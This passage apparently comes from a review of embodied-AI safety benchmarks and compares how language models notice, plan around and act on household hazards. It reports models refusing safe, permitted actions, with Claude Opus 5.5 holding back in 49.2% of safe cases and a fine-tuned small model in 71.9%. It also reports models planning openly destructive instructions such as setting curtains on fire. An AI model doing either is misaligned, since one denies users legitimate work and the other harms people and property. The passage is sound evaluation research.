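Gemini 3 Pro's scores on pictures are probably too high, because the same model screened the pictures for the dataset. In a sample of 394 pictures, it rejected 125 that human annotators had accepted. The remaining pictures therefore over-represent hazards that Gemini 3 Pro can detect.

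### Describing the scene before acting

If models know what is dangerous but fail to see it, making a robot describe the scene carefully should make it safer. Sima and colleagues tested this on the IS-Bench tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B. They also built a three-part memory system, and their tests with some parts removed roughly match the steps in the table at the start of this section.

A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, builds a scene graph from the camera images and updates it after each action. Rules check the robot's next intended step against the graph, so a plan to put food on a plate marked "stained" triggers a warning. The robot then receives stored advice on how and when to remove the hazard.

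| Qwen3-VL-8B | Completed safely (%) | "Before" conditions met (%) | "After" conditions met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 18.4 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| Describes the scene first | 20.0 | 17.2 | 42.8 |
| Reasons about safety first | 30.2 | 40.0 | 61.1 |
| Receives the scene graph | 28.0 | 19.2 | 57.5 |
| Receives the rule when it applies | 28.1 | 35.6 | 55.4 |
| Full system | 48.7 | 46.8 | 89.4 |

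Describing the scene first raised the safe success rate by 1.6 percentage points, or two or three tasks out of about 150, and did not increase the share of "before" conditions met. With the same model and images, reasoning about safety first more than doubled that share.

The scene graph raised the "after" score by 11 points but the "before" score by only 2. Sima and colleagues conclude that a model can perceive a state accurately and still fail to predict how its next action will turn that state into a hazard. However, the graph comes from a fallible model and may have left out the stain.

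The full system's results make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Its rules can issue a warning only when the graph contains the hazardous state. The full system met 46.8% of the "before" conditions, compared with 19.2% for the robot that had only the graph. So for about a quarter of these conditions, the graph-only robot probably had the information it needed but did not use it. The estimate is rough because the two versions did not trigger exactly the same conditions.

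Different kinds of help also worked for the two kinds of condition. For "before" conditions, stating the rule at the right moment produced the largest gain (16 points over the graph alone), which suggests that the robot had not recognised the danger. For "after" conditions, stating the rule added nothing, while advice on how and when to act added 34 points. The robot may well have recognised that a running tap was a problem but turned it off too early or not at all.

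The three-way division leaves out forgetting, which can also make a robot miss a hazard. When Sima and colleagues rebuilt the graph from the current images at every step instead of updating it, the "after" score fell from 89.4% to 72.3%. A rebuilt graph omits a running tap that the robot saw earlier but that is now outside the camera's view.

### Removing perception altogether

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) removed perception entirely by giving language models each household scene as structured text, with properties such as an object's material, temperature and cleanliness. In one test, the models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner. In the other, they wrote complete plans for 243 tasks. These scenes are much more crowded than those in IS-Bench, averaging 96 objects and 12 potential hazards.

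| Model | Unsafe actions recognised (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Completed safely (%) | Completed safely with all aids (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 93.4 | 35.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 83.1 | 25.1 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 82.3 | 25.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 55.6 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 72.4 | 16.5 | 44.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro recognised nearly every unsafe action but completed only about a third of the tasks safely. Its recognition score slightly overstates its ability to identify hazards, because it also called 23% of the safe actions unsafe. Perception errors cannot explain any of the unsafe plans, since the text stated every relevant property.

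A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so some gap would exist even if the model applied its knowledge consistently. If Gemini 3 Pro avoided each of 12 hazards 99.2% of the time, independently, it would avoid all of them in 0.992¹², or 91%, of tasks. In fact, 37% of its plans were free of hazards. For Qwen3-32B, the same calculation gives 36%, against an actual 28%, so accumulated small risks could explain most of its unsafe plans. The calculation probably overstates this effect, because a robot that happens to pick a clean plate never has to deal with the dirty one.

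The last column shows results with three aids: examples of safe plans, general safety guidelines, and a step in which the model reviews its plan before execution. The guidelines alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's safe success from 35.8% to 67.5%. They contained no information about the scene and probably added little to what the model had already learned about danger, so they must have worked mostly as a reminder. Llama 3.3 70B gained less than one percentage point from the same guidelines.

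Many of the hazards are mild. As in IS-Bench, an otherwise successful task counts as unsafe if a cabinet is left open. But Farag and colleagues found that, across the different prompts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still triggered about 15% of the hazards in the second-highest severity class, which includes putting an electrical device in water.

### Reconciling the results

The laboratory study suggests that models have knowledge about what is dangerous but can't recognize hazards visually. In the memory study and CAPSafe, models had access to the relevant facts and still behaved unsafely. These findings are compatible because the studies gave the models different tasks.

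Chakraborty and colleagues asked directly whether a scene was hazardous, so the models did not have to identify safety as relevant. Because the models also had enough knowledge, perception was the main remaining limit. The household tests instead assigned a chore, such as putting an apple on a plate. A model can receive the word "stained" in its input while planning that chore and fail to account for what it implies. CAPSafe tests both kinds of prompt without images, and models recognized hazards far better when asked about safety directly.

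The hazards also differ in whether they depend on what the robot does next. A chemical spill is dangerous whatever the observer plans to do, so recognizing the hazard mostly requires describing the spill accurately. A stained plate becomes a hazard only when the robot is about to put food on it, so the robot has to consider the stain together with its own next step. That would explain why the memory study's graph helped so little with the "before" conditions.

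Finally, scene graphs vary in quality. The laboratory graphs were correct by design and contained little irrelevant information, whereas a model generated Sima and colleagues' graph from a view of a whole kitchen. When Chakraborty and colleagues had models build their own graphs from the pictures, the benefit shrank in the same way. Claude's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.70, and neither Gemini model improved.

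If this account is right, a better camera will do little to make a robot safer until the robot also checks each step for danger. Once it does, its safety will be limited by what it can see. Researchers could test this account by running the same household tasks with images or accurate descriptions, each with and without a question about whether the next step is safe.

### Recognising a danger and going ahead

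A model can also identify an action as harmful and plan it anyway. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave five models openly dangerous instructions in simulated homes, such as setting fire to the curtains, and scored perception, planning and execution separately. In the perception test, the models named 95% to 100% of the objects in the simulator's records, but they varied widely in how often they planned the dangerous tasks.

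| Response to the instruction (%) | Harm to people: refused | Harm to people: planned | Damage to surroundings: refused | Damage to surroundings: planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90.0 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 75.1 |
| Grok 2 | 60.2 | 38.2 | 4.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 52.9 | 3.6 | 89.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2 | 62.7 | 2.4 | 74.9 |

GPT-4o refused most instructions to harm people but few to damage the home. It named every object in both cases, so differences in object recognition can't explain the pattern. However, the perception score covers only the names of objects, not their states, so a model could score 100% and still miss that a burner is hot. The danger is also clear from the wording of the instructions, which makes these results weak evidence about hazards that a robot has to notice for itself.

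The models carried out only 5% to 22% of the instructions to damage the surroundings, mostly because their plans failed in the simulator. A more capable robot with the same plans would do more damage, so the low execution scores could easily give a false impression of safety.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested more recent models on hazards that arise during ordinary tasks. The models saw generated images of a robot at work and chose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. Cui and colleagues then checked whether the model had identified the risk and whether its proposed action would deal with it. These are the results for image sequences in which the right response was to proceed with precautions.

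| Error rate (%) | Chose the wrong response | Misidentified the risk, after the right response | Handled it badly, after both were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.9 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.6 | 6.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.3 | 11.5 | 28.6 |

Even after GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and correctly explained the danger, its next action or precautions were inadequate in more than a quarter of cases. Strong models therefore still have trouble acting on dangers they recognise. The first column is less informative because a model can choose the wrong response for any of the three reasons.

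The tasks depended less on images than their design suggests. On tasks with a single image, GPT-5.6 Sol got every part of the decision right in 50.3% of cases with the image and 32.3% when given the instruction without it, so many of its correct decisions didn't require perception.

These models more often held back when it was safe to proceed than failed to notice danger. In the single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose simply to proceed in 4.6% of the cases that called for caution, but it held back in 49.2% of the cases where proceeding was safe. As in the laboratory study, the prompt had already mentioned safety. Training can make models even more cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples, it never simply proceeded in an image sequence that called for caution, but it also held back in 71.9% of the harmless ones. A low rate of missed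 hazards is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.
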